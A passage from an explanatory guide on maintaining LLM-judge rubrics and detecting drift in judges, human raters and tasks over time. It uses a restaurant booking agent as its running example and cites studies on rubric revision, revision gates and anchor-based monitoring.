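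Suppose instead that the waiter unknowingly regrades 40 runs and changes ten verdicts, nine of them from pass to fail. Inconsistency alone would produce a split at least this uneven only about 2% of the time, so the waiter has probably become stricter. But tiredness could also make someone stricter. The evidence of learning is more convincing if the waiter can write down the new rule and a colleague who applies it to new runs reaches the same verdicts.

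It is harder to tell whether a grader has learned something or has lowered the standard to suit the agent. The developers who settled for "most" proper nouns may have realised that "all" was needlessly strict, or they may have stopped requiring something the model did badly. To check, the restaurant can ask whether it would accept the same behaviour from a new waiter. It wouldn't need a waiter to repeat a phone number already in the booking system, but it would object if the waiter often forgot to ask for a time.

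### What to grade again after a change

Shankar and colleagues compare their participants to teachers who adjust a marking scheme as they read more students' work and then regrade the earlier work. If graders have answered each criterion separately, they often need to repeat only part of the work:

| Change | What to grade again |
|---|---|
| New criterion | Every labelled run, on that criterion only |
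| Stricter wording | Runs that passed the old wording |
| More lenient wording | Runs that failed the old wording |
| New wording that could change verdicts either way | Every labelled run, on that criterion only |
| Deleted criterion, new weights or new pass rule | Nothing; recalculate from the stored answers |

When graders give a whole run a single thumbs up or down, the team can't find the runs that failed a particular criterion unless the graders also write down their reasons.

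Code can do some of the relabelling. *Provenance Guided Incremental Learning Under Evolving Concept Definitions* (2026) proposes finding the cases that a new definition affects, relabelling them automatically where the definition is exact, and asking people only about ambiguous cases. For example, if the restaurant raises its limit from eight guests to ten, code can find and relabel every booking for nine or ten. But people have to read the runs to relabel them if the restaurant replaces "offers to split a large party" with "makes a reasonable alternative offer".

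Regrading only the failures can bias the results. Suppose 30 of 100 runs failed a criterion, and graders change 10% of their verdicts at random. Regrading those 30 will turn about three into passes even if the new wording makes no difference. Regrading the 70 passes would also turn about seven into failures, but the team never regrades them. The team should also regrade some runs that the new wording shouldn't affect and count how many verdicts change.

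### Revising a rubric with labels

A model can use people's labels to revise a rubric. Asgari and colleagues tested this with their security reports, starting from the model-generated rubric that passed only 5.6% of correct ones. They took 36 reports from four of their 12 invented systems and gave Claude Opus 5.5 each report with its pass or fail label, the judge's verdict and the judge's answer on every criterion. The model had to infer the standard behind the labels and apply it to the rubrics for all 12 systems.

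After one revision, the rubric passed 81% to 83% of correct reports and still rejected every flawed one. These figures include the 36 reports the model had studied. On the other eight systems, it passed 75% of correct reports.

For a cloud storage system, the model removed a criterion that required security recommendations and another about minor settings. It also added an open-ended criterion for whether the report mentioned every other weakness in the system. Across the 12 systems, such criteria caught all 12 reports with an omission that the author of the hand-written rubric hadn't planned for. Each label was just a pass or fail for one report, with no explanation. At five minutes per report, a person could provide 36 labels in three hours.

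Tests written by the model could not replace labels. In an earlier attempt to repair the same rubric, the model wrote 72 test reports and said which should pass. The judge agreed with the model on at least 71 of them in every round, yet after three rounds the rubric still passed only 5.6% of the correct real reports. The model had included security recommendations in the reports it meant to pass, so the tests repeated the rubric's mistake.

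### Letting a model revise a rubric without labels

Asgari and colleagues then had models revise two rubrics for four rounds without any labels. One rubric was hand-written, and the other, which they call the label-taught rubric, had already been revised with 36 labels. They told the models to look for ambiguity, gaps, criteria that another judge might misread, and flaws that no criterion would catch.

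| Reviser | Hand-written rubric: correct reports passed | Label-taught rubric: unplanned omissions caught |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting rubric) | 97% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, first attempt | 6% | 25% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, second attempt | 11% | 8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 64% | 25% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 6% | 67% |
| Opus, number of criteria fixed | 72% | 17% |
| Opus, may only delete or merge | 100% | 100% |

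The hand-written rubric became too strict, mainly because the models added requirements for security recommendations. The number of criteria requiring a recommendation, across all 12 systems, rose from one at the start to 13 after four rounds with Opus.

The models' revisions removed or narrowed the label-taught rubric's open-ended criterion. Opus deleted it from nearly every system's rubric, calling it vague in one note. Sonnet replaced it with a closed list of the weaknesses it expected. Haiku kept it but, for several systems, wrote the expected answer into the question. A restaurant's equivalent might be "follows every other rule in the instructions". A reviser could easily dismiss that as vague, but it may be the only criterion that catches a broken rule nobody thought to list.

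Across all 12 series of revisions, the models deleted 186 criteria. Of these, 78 had caught a flawed report that no other criterion caught, and only two had helped to fail a correct report. Keeping the number of criteria constant didn't solve the problem, because the models could still rewrite them.

Allowing the model only to delete or merge criteria did no lasting harm on the security reports, partly because the model couldn't add demands. But the instructions also required at least four criteria per system, and the hand-written rubric had shrunk from six to four, so the experiment doesn't show what further deletions would have done.

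The same pattern appeared on two collections with human labels: SummEdits, which contains summaries of conversations, and RAGTruth. Opus first revised a generated rubric using 46 or 48 labelled examples, then reviewed the result for two rounds without labels. Each cell shows the share of good texts passed and the share of bad ones caught, on examples that the model hadn't seen:

| Rubric | SummEdits | RAGTruth |
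|---|---|---|
| Generated by a model | 73%, 80% | 43%, 91% |
| Revised with labels | 78%, 82% | 71%, 89% |
| Then revised freely without labels | 59%, 86% | 48%, 95% |
| Then revised with the number of criteria fixed | 61%, 86% | 52%, 93% |
| Then revised only by deleting and merging | 71%, 86% | 70%, 88% |

On RAGTruth, the annotators had accepted small errors in minor details. Opus removed that exemption during its own review, on the grounds that a misquoted number or date is unfaithful even in a minor detail. That standard is defensible but stricter than the annotators'. Deleting and merging criteria was also less safe on SummEdits, where merging made the criteria longer and four more good summaries failed, though that difference could be due to chance.

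*SkillCoach* (2026) reports that rubrics for agents improved through self-revision, based on Gemini 3.1 Pro's comparison of 50 pairs of rubrics with human-made reference material. The comparison ignored whether the agents' work had passed, and a rubric can cover more of the reference material but still fail more good runs. Asgari and colleagues used only Claude models as revisers, so models from other companies might add different requirements.

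### Four gates for accepting a revision

Developers usually test a change to software before they accept it. Asgari and colleagues tried four such gates on the ten series in which models could add or rewrite criteria:

| Gate | Rule | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Regression test | Reject the whole revision if it passes at least two fewer correct reports or catches at least two fewer flawed ones in the labelled set, or misses an unplanned omission that the old version caught | Damage that doesn't appear in the labelled set |
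| Provenance freeze | Keep every criterion that came from a person or from labels, and block new ones that fail more than half of all reports | New criteria that wrongly fail a smaller share |
| Shapley gate | Block any deletion that would lose a unique catch, any addition that helps to fail a correct report, and any rewrite that does either | The value of criteria for rare flaws |
| Combination | Apply the freeze and the Shapley gate together | Rewrites that look like new criteria, and standards expressed in part of a criterion |

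The regression test rejected every revision in nine of the ten series. In the tenth, it accepted Sonnet's revision of the hand-written rubric because the revision changed no verdict on the four labelled systems. On the other eight systems, the revised rubric passed 71% of correct reports, down from 96%.

The freeze doesn't need labels at the time of the revision, and it kept the open-ended criterion in every series, so the rubric still caught all the unplanned omissions. But some of Haiku's new criteria failed only a minority of reports, so they got past the gate and lowered the share of correct reports passed to 83%.

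The Shapley gate prevented most of the added strictness, but it let the models delete the open-ended criterion. Each system had only one report with an unplanned omission, and the researchers hid that report's label when they tested the gate on it, so no evidence remained that the criterion was useful. The revised rubrics caught only 25% to 50% of these omissions.

The combination kept passing at least 92% of correct reports with the hand-written rubric and caught every unplanned omission with the label-taught one. It failed once, when Sonnet reworded the open-ended criterion so heavily that the software treated it as new. The new version failed some correct reports, which lowered the share passed from 75% to 58%.

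On the human-labelled collections, these were the results for free revision of the label-taught rubrics, again as good texts passed and bad texts caught:

| Gate | SummEdits | RAGTruth |
|---|---|---|
| Reject every revision | 78%, 82% | 71%, 89% |
| Accept every revision | 59%, 86% | 48%, 95% |
| Regression test | 59%, 86% | 71%, 89% |
| Provenance freeze | 63%, 86% | 54%, 95% |
| Shapley gate | 65%, 86% | 59%, 84% |
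| Combination | 69%, 86% | 71%, 91% |

The regression test missed the damage on SummEdits because it used the same labelled examples that had been used to teach the rubric, and on those examples the new version passed only one fewer good summary than the old one. The freeze protected only 7 of the 11 SummEdits criteria, because some of what the model had learned from the labels was in individual clauses of criteria that otherwise matched the generated draft.

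Rejecting every revision (the first row) did about as well as the combination on RAGTruth and better on SummEdits. On the security reports, the combination also mostly kept the rubrics at their starting quality. For the storage system, it kept all six hand-written criteria and accepted six of the model's, yet the hand-written rubrics as a whole caught no more flawed reports than before. The gates limited the harm from bad revisions, but the experiments provide little evidence that the gates let good ones through.

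In one exception, Opus revised the RAGTruth rubric with the number of criteria fixed, and the Shapley gate alone produced a rubric that passed 86% of faithful responses and caught 93% of unfaithful ones, better than the starting rubric on both measures. The combination blocked this improvement because it had frozen all ten criteria. A freeze should therefore stop a model from changing human criteria automatically, but people should still be able to approve a change after seeing the evidence.

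### A procedure for revising the rubric

The restaurant can revise its rubric on fixed dates, such as once a quarter. Between those dates, graders write down proposed changes but continue to use the current version. A revision then has five steps:

1. For every proposed change, record the reason and the run or house rule that prompted it. *Feedback-to-Rubrics* (2026), which derives criteria from experts' comments, recommends repairing existing criteria before adding new ones. It also advises merging only true duplicates and never deleting a criterion just to shorten the list.
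2. Regrade the labelled runs that the change affects.
3. Compare the old and new versions on labelled runs, including some that weren't used to write the change. *EverydayBench* (2026), a benchmark of everyday digital tasks, revises its criteria until they accept valid alternative results and penalise known failures. The labelled set should contain at least two examples of each rare fault, as Asgari and colleagues recommend.
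4. Have a person approve every change to a criterion that came from people or labels. A model can suggest changes, but it shouldn't add or tighten criteria unattended.
5. Release the result under a new version number, even if only a weight or a judge's setting has changed, and keep the old version.

A record of where each criterion came from makes the fourth step possible. The restaurant's record might look like this:

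| Criterion | Source | Evidence | Status in version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses parties over the limit | House rules | Caught the party of 12 | Active; limit raised from 8 to 10 |
| Offers an alternative when it declines | Waiter's comment | Only criterion to catch two bad runs | Active |
| Repeats the phone number | Model's draft | Wrongly failed six good runs | Retired |
| Explains the holiday menu | Guest's comment | No catches since January | Dormant |

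The dormant status comes from *When the Critic Falls Behind* (2026), which updates a rubric alongside an agent that improves itself. New criteria start on probation, and dormant ones can return if the faults they check for reappear. Making a criterion dormant is safer than deleting one that has caught nothing recently.

Scores from different versions aren't directly comparable. If the restaurant still has its March runs, it can have the judge regrade them with the new rubric. If that would cost too much, perhaps because people supply the scores, it can grade a smaller linking set under both versions. Suppose 200 runs give these results:

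| | New version passes | New version fails |
|---|---|---|
| Old version passes | 140 | 20 |
| Old version fails | 4 | 36 |

The pass rate falls from 80% to 72%, so the new version is 8 points stricter on these runs. If $b$ runs pass only the old version and $c$ pass only the new one, the standard error of the difference over $n$ runs is

$$\frac{\sqrt{b+c-(b-c)^2/n}}{n}=\frac{\sqrt{24-16^2/200}}{200},$$

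or 2.4 points.

Suppose the agent passed 82% of runs in March under the old version and 79% in June under the new one. It seems to have become worse. But the new version passes 140 of the 160 runs that the old one passed, and 4 of the 40 that the old one failed. Applied to March, these rates give

$$0.82\times\frac{140}{160}+0.18\times\frac{4}{40}=0.74,$$

so the agent probably improved by about 5 points.

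Subtracting 8 points from every old score would work only near a pass rate of 80%. By this calculation, an agent that passed 50% under the old version would pass about 49% under the new one, not 42%. The conversion rates can also differ between agents. A new criterion for offering alternatives will lower scores much more for an agent that never offers them than for one that usually does. The linking set should therefore include runs from both the March and June agents, and the team should check whether the rates are similar for both.

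The team needs to treat changes in house rules separately. The agent was right to refuse a party of nine in March, so that refusal shouldn't count as a failure just because the limit later rose to ten. The team can leave requests for nine or ten guests out of the comparison, or judge each run by the limit that applied at the time.

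## Detecting changes in judges, raters and tasks over time

Suppose the reservation agent's pass rate falls from 87% in September to 81% in November, although nobody has edited the rubric. The agent may have become worse. But the judge's provider may also have changed the model, the people who grade runs may have become stricter, or guests may be making harder requests. The team can separate these causes by varying one thing at a time:

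| Possible cause | Check | Sign that this is the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Worse agent | Give the old and current agents the same requests in a test copy of the booking system | The current agent scores lower |
| Changed judge | Have the current judge regrade old runs | The old runs get different scores |
| Stricter people | Mix old runs in with the new ones that people grade | The old runs get lower scores |
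| Different tasks | Compare pass rates for each type of request | Each type's rate is steady, but the mix has changed |

The last check needs no new grading. Suppose the agent passes 90% of requests from small parties and 60% of those from large ones in both months, but the share of large parties has risen from 10% to 30%. The expected pass rates are then

$$0.9\times90\%+0.1\times60\%=87\%\quad\text{and}\quad0.7\times90\%+0.3\times60\%=81\%.$$

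The change in the mix of tasks explains the whole fall. The agent still fails more guests than before, but the team should work on large parties instead of searching the latest update for a bug. If the rates within each type had changed too, the team could weight November's rates by September's mix to see how much of the fall remained.

### Using anchors to check the judge

Li proposes a way to notice a changed judge while monitoring continues. It uses an anchor set and works in five steps:

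1. Before monitoring starts, people label a fixed set of items, and the team freezes both the items and the labels.
2. The judge scores every anchor once. The average difference between its scores and the human labels is the baseline.
3. During monitoring, the current judge regrades one randomly chosen anchor at regular intervals, for example after every tenth new run.
4. Each regrading adds to or reduces the evidence that the judge has changed.
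5. If an alarm goes off, a rule decides whether to blame the judge or the system it grades.

A worse agent can't affect the anchors, because they are old runs that never change. For the restaurant, each anchor has to include the whole run, with the tool results and the house rules that applied at the time, so that the judge always sees the same evidence.

With the judge's score $y$ and the human label $h$ both on a scale from 0 to 1, the gap is

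$$g=\frac{y-h+1}{2}.$$

A gap of 0.5 means the judge and the people agree, and a higher gap means the judge is more lenient. The baseline $g_0$ doesn't have to be 0.5, because the method detects only changes.

The evidence that the judge has become stricter starts at 1. Each regraded anchor multiplies it by

$$1+\lambda(g_0-g).$$

A second total, for a more lenient judge, uses $g-g_0$ instead. A larger bet, $\lambda$, makes each gap change the total more, and Li's method sets $\lambda$ using only earlier gaps. If the judge hasn't changed, the multipliers average 1, and the chance that such a total ever reaches 40 is at most 1 in 40, no matter how often the team checks it. With $R$ criteria, two directions and an accepted false-alarm probability of $\alpha$, the threshold is $2R/\alpha$, which is 40 for one criterion and $\alpha=0.05$.

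Suppose the restaurant's judge has a baseline gap of 0.55, so it scores runs 0.10 higher than people do. After an unannounced update, the gap falls to 0.475, which means that the judge now scores them 0.05 lower. With a fixed bet of 1.5, each anchor multiplies the evidence by

$$1+1.5\times(0.55-0.475)=1.1125.$$

Since $1.1125^{35}$ is about 42, the alarm goes off after 35 anchors. With one anchor for every ten new runs, that takes 350 runs, or three to four days for a restaurant with 3,000 runs a month. If the judge had become more lenient and the gap had risen to 0.625, the other total would have grown at the same rate.

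In practice, gaps vary from anchor to anchor, which delays the alarm. If half the anchors gave a gap of 0.325 and half gave 0.625, the average would still be 0.475, but it would take about 43 anchors for the evidence to reach the threshold.

A separate alarm goes off when the scores of new runs fall too far. If the anchor alarm goes off without this score alarm, before it, or within $W$ runs after it, the rule attributes the change to the judge. If the score alarm goes off and the anchor alarm doesn't follow within $W$ runs, the rule attributes the change to the system. With a $W$ of 300, the restaurant would wait for 300 more runs after the score alarm before attributing the change to the system. "The system" includes the tasks as well as the agent, so the team still has to check whether the requests have changed.

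### How well the anchor method worked

Li tested the method on single responses, not agent runs. One dataset, HelpSteer2, contains replies from AI assistants, and the other, TL;DR, contains summaries. Each test used 1,200 items, with a change after the first 300, and regraded one of 200 anchors after every fifth item. These are the results with a $W$ of 300:

| | HelpSteer2 | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
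| More lenient judge version: detected | 60 of 60 | 50 of 60 |
| Stricter judge prompt: blamed on the judge | 110 of 120 | 120 of 120 |
| Worse responses: blamed on the system | 41 of 60 | 56 of 60 |
| No change: false alarms | 2 of 60 | 2 of 60 |
| No change: false alarms from a rolling test | 75% | 67% |

The 60 version changes are all the same change, from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash, replayed with 60 random draws of the data. Two of the 60 alarms seem to have gone off before the change, since a comparison elsewhere in the paper counts 97% of the changes as detected. The method never attributed this change to the system, but that was partly guaranteed because the new judge is more lenient and so can't trigger an alarm for falling scores.

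The stricter prompt is a better test of the rule, though it too is a single change. In half of the 120 tests, the responses had also become worse, and Li counts "judge" as the right answer in those tests too. So when the rule's answer is "judge", the agent may also have become worse. The restaurant should restore or recalibrate the judge, regrade the recent runs, and look at the agent's scores again.

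Li describes the rolling test in the last row as standard industry practice. It compares the recent gap with the baseline after every new score, each time with a 5% chance of a false alarm. Even 20 independent tests of this kind would have a 64% chance of producing at least one false alarm. An older method, Page–Hinkley, kept false alarms to 8% on HelpSteer2 after calibration, but detected the new judge version only 8% of the time.

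Anchors have to be regraded often enough to detect a change in the judge. When Li used 50 anchors and regraded one after every 20 items, the method detected the version change in only 4 of 60 tests on each dataset. With a larger artificial change that made the judge stricter, the method wrongly attributed the change to the system in 48 of 60 tests on HelpSteer2, because the falling scores triggered their alarm long before the anchors triggered theirs. Increasing the wait $W$ from 50 to 150 and then 300 reduced the number of strict-prompt tests wrongly attributed to the system from 29 to 18 and then 10.

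Li's full monitoring system uses a cheap judge on every item and an expensive one on 30% of them, and combines the results using prediction-powered inference. With the anchors, it cost about 64% as much as using the expensive judge on everything, or up to 73% with the longest wait. A version that cost 21% as much missed most of the real declines in quality. If the restaurant's judge already grades every run, one anchor per ten runs would add 10% to the number of gradings. Labelling 200 anchors at five minutes each would take one person about 17 hours.

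The anchors' frozen labels can't show a change in what people want. Suppose staff once liked long explanations of the cancellation policy but now prefer one sentence. If the judge still rates long explanations highly, the gap between its scores and the labels stays the same and no alarm goes off. If the team updates the judge's instructions to prefer short explanations, the gap grows and sets off an alarm even though the judge is now right. Li recommends having people relabel the anchors from time to time.

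The method also pools all topics, so it may miss a judge that has changed only on large parties. It tracks the average gap, so it can also miss a judge that has become stricter on some runs and more lenient on others.

### Changes that an average can hide

Opposite shifts of this kind do occur. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, had old and new versions of three judges grade the same machine learning research proposals. They measured changes in the average score in standard deviations (SD):

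| New judge version | Change on 48 anchors | Change on other proposals | Share of the top 30% replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | 0.31 SD more lenient | 0.33 SD more lenient | 37% |
| Gemma 3 to 4 | 0.30 SD stricter | 0.11 SD stricter | 39% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 | 0.65 SD more lenient | 0.45 SD more lenient | 59% |

The small change in Gemma's average score on the other proposals was within the margin of error. But the new version was 0.80 SD stricter on the weakest third and 0.43 SD more lenient on the strongest third. The new Mistral version gave the same score to 93% of proposals. Its written comments were still specific to each proposal, so someone who read only the comments would not have noticed the problem.

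Some of the turnover in the last column would have happened without a new version, because judges don't repeat their own scores exactly. Changing the version added 12 percentage points for Qwen, 35 for Gemma and 14 for Mistral.

Zhang and Yang suggest grading the anchors about 200 times in total before a new judge goes into use, and then asking three questions in order:

1. **Can it still tell good work from bad?** If more than half of its scores are identical, or good and bad anchors get nearly the same scores, the team shouldn't use it.
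2. **Has the order changed more than it does when one version grades twice?** If so, the team should regrade the old work or keep the old judge.
3. **Do more than 10% of pass/fail verdicts differ?** If so, the team should recalibrate the scores using the anchors.

The restaurant's anchors would need a balance of good and bad runs for the first question, because a sound judge might give most of them a 5 if nearly all were good. The researchers also chose these thresholds after seeing much of their data. When they applied the thresholds to a change from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, they found that they should recalibrate. Recalibrating reduced pass/fail disagreements on other proposals from 33% to 19%.

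If the team knows when the judge changed, it can use a simpler test than Li's and compare both versions' scores on the same anchors. *LLM Judges as Raters* tried this on five version changes, using student essays marked out of 1,000. All five shifted the average, by between 19 and 133 points, and three of them made the judge stricter. Regrading 20 essays was usually enough to detect four of the shifts, while the 19-point one needed about 100. As a rough guide, detecting a shift of $\delta$ with 80% probability takes

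$$n\approx8\left(\frac{s}{\delta}\right)^2$$

anchors, where $s$ is the standard deviation of the differences between the two versions' scores. If these differences have a standard deviation of 0.6 on a 1 to 5 scale, detecting a shift of 0.3 takes about 32. The team should save the old judge's scores, because it may not be able to produce them later. One provider withdrew a judge partway through the essay study.

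*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) found no reliable change in judging accuracy between successive releases of the MiniMax model on four datasets. But three of the datasets only asked the judge to choose the better of two responses, so they can't show whether it has become more lenient.

### When the people change

A new grader can have the same effect as a new judge. *Reliability of AI Agents* (Zhang and Esposito, 2026) studied an agent that conducts job interviews by voice and video. Between March and August 2026, three reviewers graded 2,611 recordings using a rubric with nine groups of criteria. Reviewer A worked throughout. Reviewer B joined in May and graded about half of each batch from then on. On the same batches, B's scores averaged 0.79 standard deviations lower than A's.

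The average score is affected by who gives the scores:

$$\text{change in average}=\text{change in agent}+\sum_r(\text{change in share of runs graded by } r)\times(\text{leniency of } r).$$

Between early May and August, the agent's adjusted score rose by 0.48 SD, but the change in reviewers lowered the average by 0.34 SD. The raw average therefore rose by only 0.13 SD (figures are rounded). Over the whole period, the raw trend was flat, while the adjusted scores improved by about 0.10 SD a month. A's scores alone improved by 0.12 SD a month, so the result doesn't depend on the adjustment.

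A single correction for each reviewer wouldn't be enough, because their differences varied by criterion. B scored the agent 1.40 SD lower than A on response speed, but almost the same on whether the video froze. Despite giving lower scores for speed, B reported critical failures less often, in 2.0% of recordings compared with 5.0% for A. The reviewers differed most on criteria that required judging degree, such as how long a pause is too long, so a restaurant can reduce the problem by specifying the limit. It should also have two people grade some of the same runs each month and estimate their differences separately for each criterion.

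Overlapping grades can't reveal a change that all the reviewers share. If A and B had both become more lenient at the same rate, their scores would have risen as if the agent were improving. People have to grade old work again to detect this.

Testing programmes do this when they reuse a question that people have to mark. Donoghue, McClellan and Hess (2022), in *Investigating Constructed-Response Scoring Over Time*, examined how the choice of old answers affects the result. Donoghue and Sgammato (2025), in *Using Ordinal Rescore Measures to Monitor Rater Drift*, give a simple example of the problem. Suppose that half of all answers get a 1 and half get a 2 on rescoring, whatever their first score was:

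| Old answers chosen | First average | Second average | Apparent change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 with a 1, 50 with a 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 | None |
| 10 with a 1, 90 with a 2 | 1.9 | 1.5 | Stricter |
| 80 with a 1, 20 with a 2 | 1.2 | 1.5 | More lenient |

The raters behave identically in all three rows. High scores are partly luck, so answers chosen for their high scores tend to score lower the next time. Donoghue and Sgammato correct for this by comparing answers that got the same first score. For example, if the restaurant regrades March's runs in June, it should take the runs that first got a 4 and compare June's scores with the scores a second person gave those runs in March. If it has no second scores from March, it can regrade a random sample of March's runs instead.

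For the same reason, a model judge can seem to have changed if the team picks anchors because the judge gave them failing grades. The team should therefore have the judge grade the anchors again after choosing them, and use only the new scores as the baseline.

Drift among trained raters can be small. Measurement Inc.'s *A New Study Examines Longitudinal Scoring Stability in a Large-Scale Assessment Program* summarises a 2019 study in which essay raters became slightly stricter on some traits and moderately more lenient on others. The estimated total effect on students' scores was less than one point, on tests with score ranges of 432 to 582 points.

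People who rate AI may change more, because they get used to better systems. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) followed 24,508 voter identifiers for at least a month and found that the same voters became harder to please, even on the same pair. It recommends comparing scores from different periods only through fixed reference items or relative judgements. Scores can also rise. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, the participating researchers gave an unchanged idea a higher average score the second time.

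### When the rubric no longer covers the work

A rubric can become incomplete even when the judge and the raters stay the same. Suppose the restaurant starts taking deposits and the agent charges some guests twice. If no criterion covers payments, those runs can still score well. New behaviour on familiar tasks can cause the same problem. An updated agent might hold a table at three different times while a guest decides, then cancel two of them. The guest gets the right booking and the agent follows every written rule, but other guests find the restaurant full in the meantime.

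Zhang and Esposito may have seen this in a test version of their interviewing agent. Reviewers graded each recording with the rubric and also rated their overall impression from 1 to 10. Between spring and early summer, the average impression fell from 8.5 to 3.9, while the average rubric score fell by only 0.13 SD. One reviewer graded almost all of these recordings, so a change of reviewer doesn't explain the fall. The engineers were working on reconnecting dropped calls around that time, but the records don't show what the reviewer disliked.

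A rubric should therefore include an overall rating, even if its wording is vague. A gap between that rating and the other criteria is a reason to read runs, but it doesn't prove that a criterion is missing. In the version that real candidates used, reviewer A's impressions also gradually fell while the rubric scores rose, but A may have become harder to please.

Fresh samples can reveal faults that the rubric doesn't cover. Each month, the restaurant can draw 60 new runs at random and have reviewers write notes on them before looking at the rubric. The reviewers then try to match each note to a criterion. A fault that matches none is a candidate for the next revision, much as AutoLibra adds criteria from comments on new runs. Reading 60 runs takes about five hours. A new fault that affects 2% of runs has a 97% chance of appearing in the samples at least once within three months.

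The team shouldn't wait that long to check changes it already knows about. In the first week of deposits, it should separately sample the runs that involve them. It can do the same for any tool, type of request or agent version that wasn't in the sample used to build the rubric.

Agents can also change without a recorded update. Much of the interviewing agent's measured improvement came in late May, when the engineers' log showed no new release. Zhang and Esposito estimate from such changes that after about five weeks without grading, the firm could no longer have ruled out a change as large as the one around its biggest update. The margin of error runs from 1 to 21 weeks, so five weeks isn't a general rule, but the estimate suggests that yearly checks would be too infrequent.

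Measures from outside the rubric can also help detect changes. Complaints about the interviews fell by about 10% a month relative to other technical complaints, which supports the adjusted scores over the flat raw average. The restaurant could compare its rubric scores with guests' complaints and the number of bookings that staff correct. If corrections rise while scores stay level, reviewers should start with the corrected bookings that the rubric passed.

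When the restaurant adds a criterion for deposits, it also needs new anchors, because the old ones can't show whether the judge grades deposits consistently. It should keep the old anchors and give the new ones their own baseline. If it averaged both sets together, the new anchors could shift the average and make it look as if the judge had changed.
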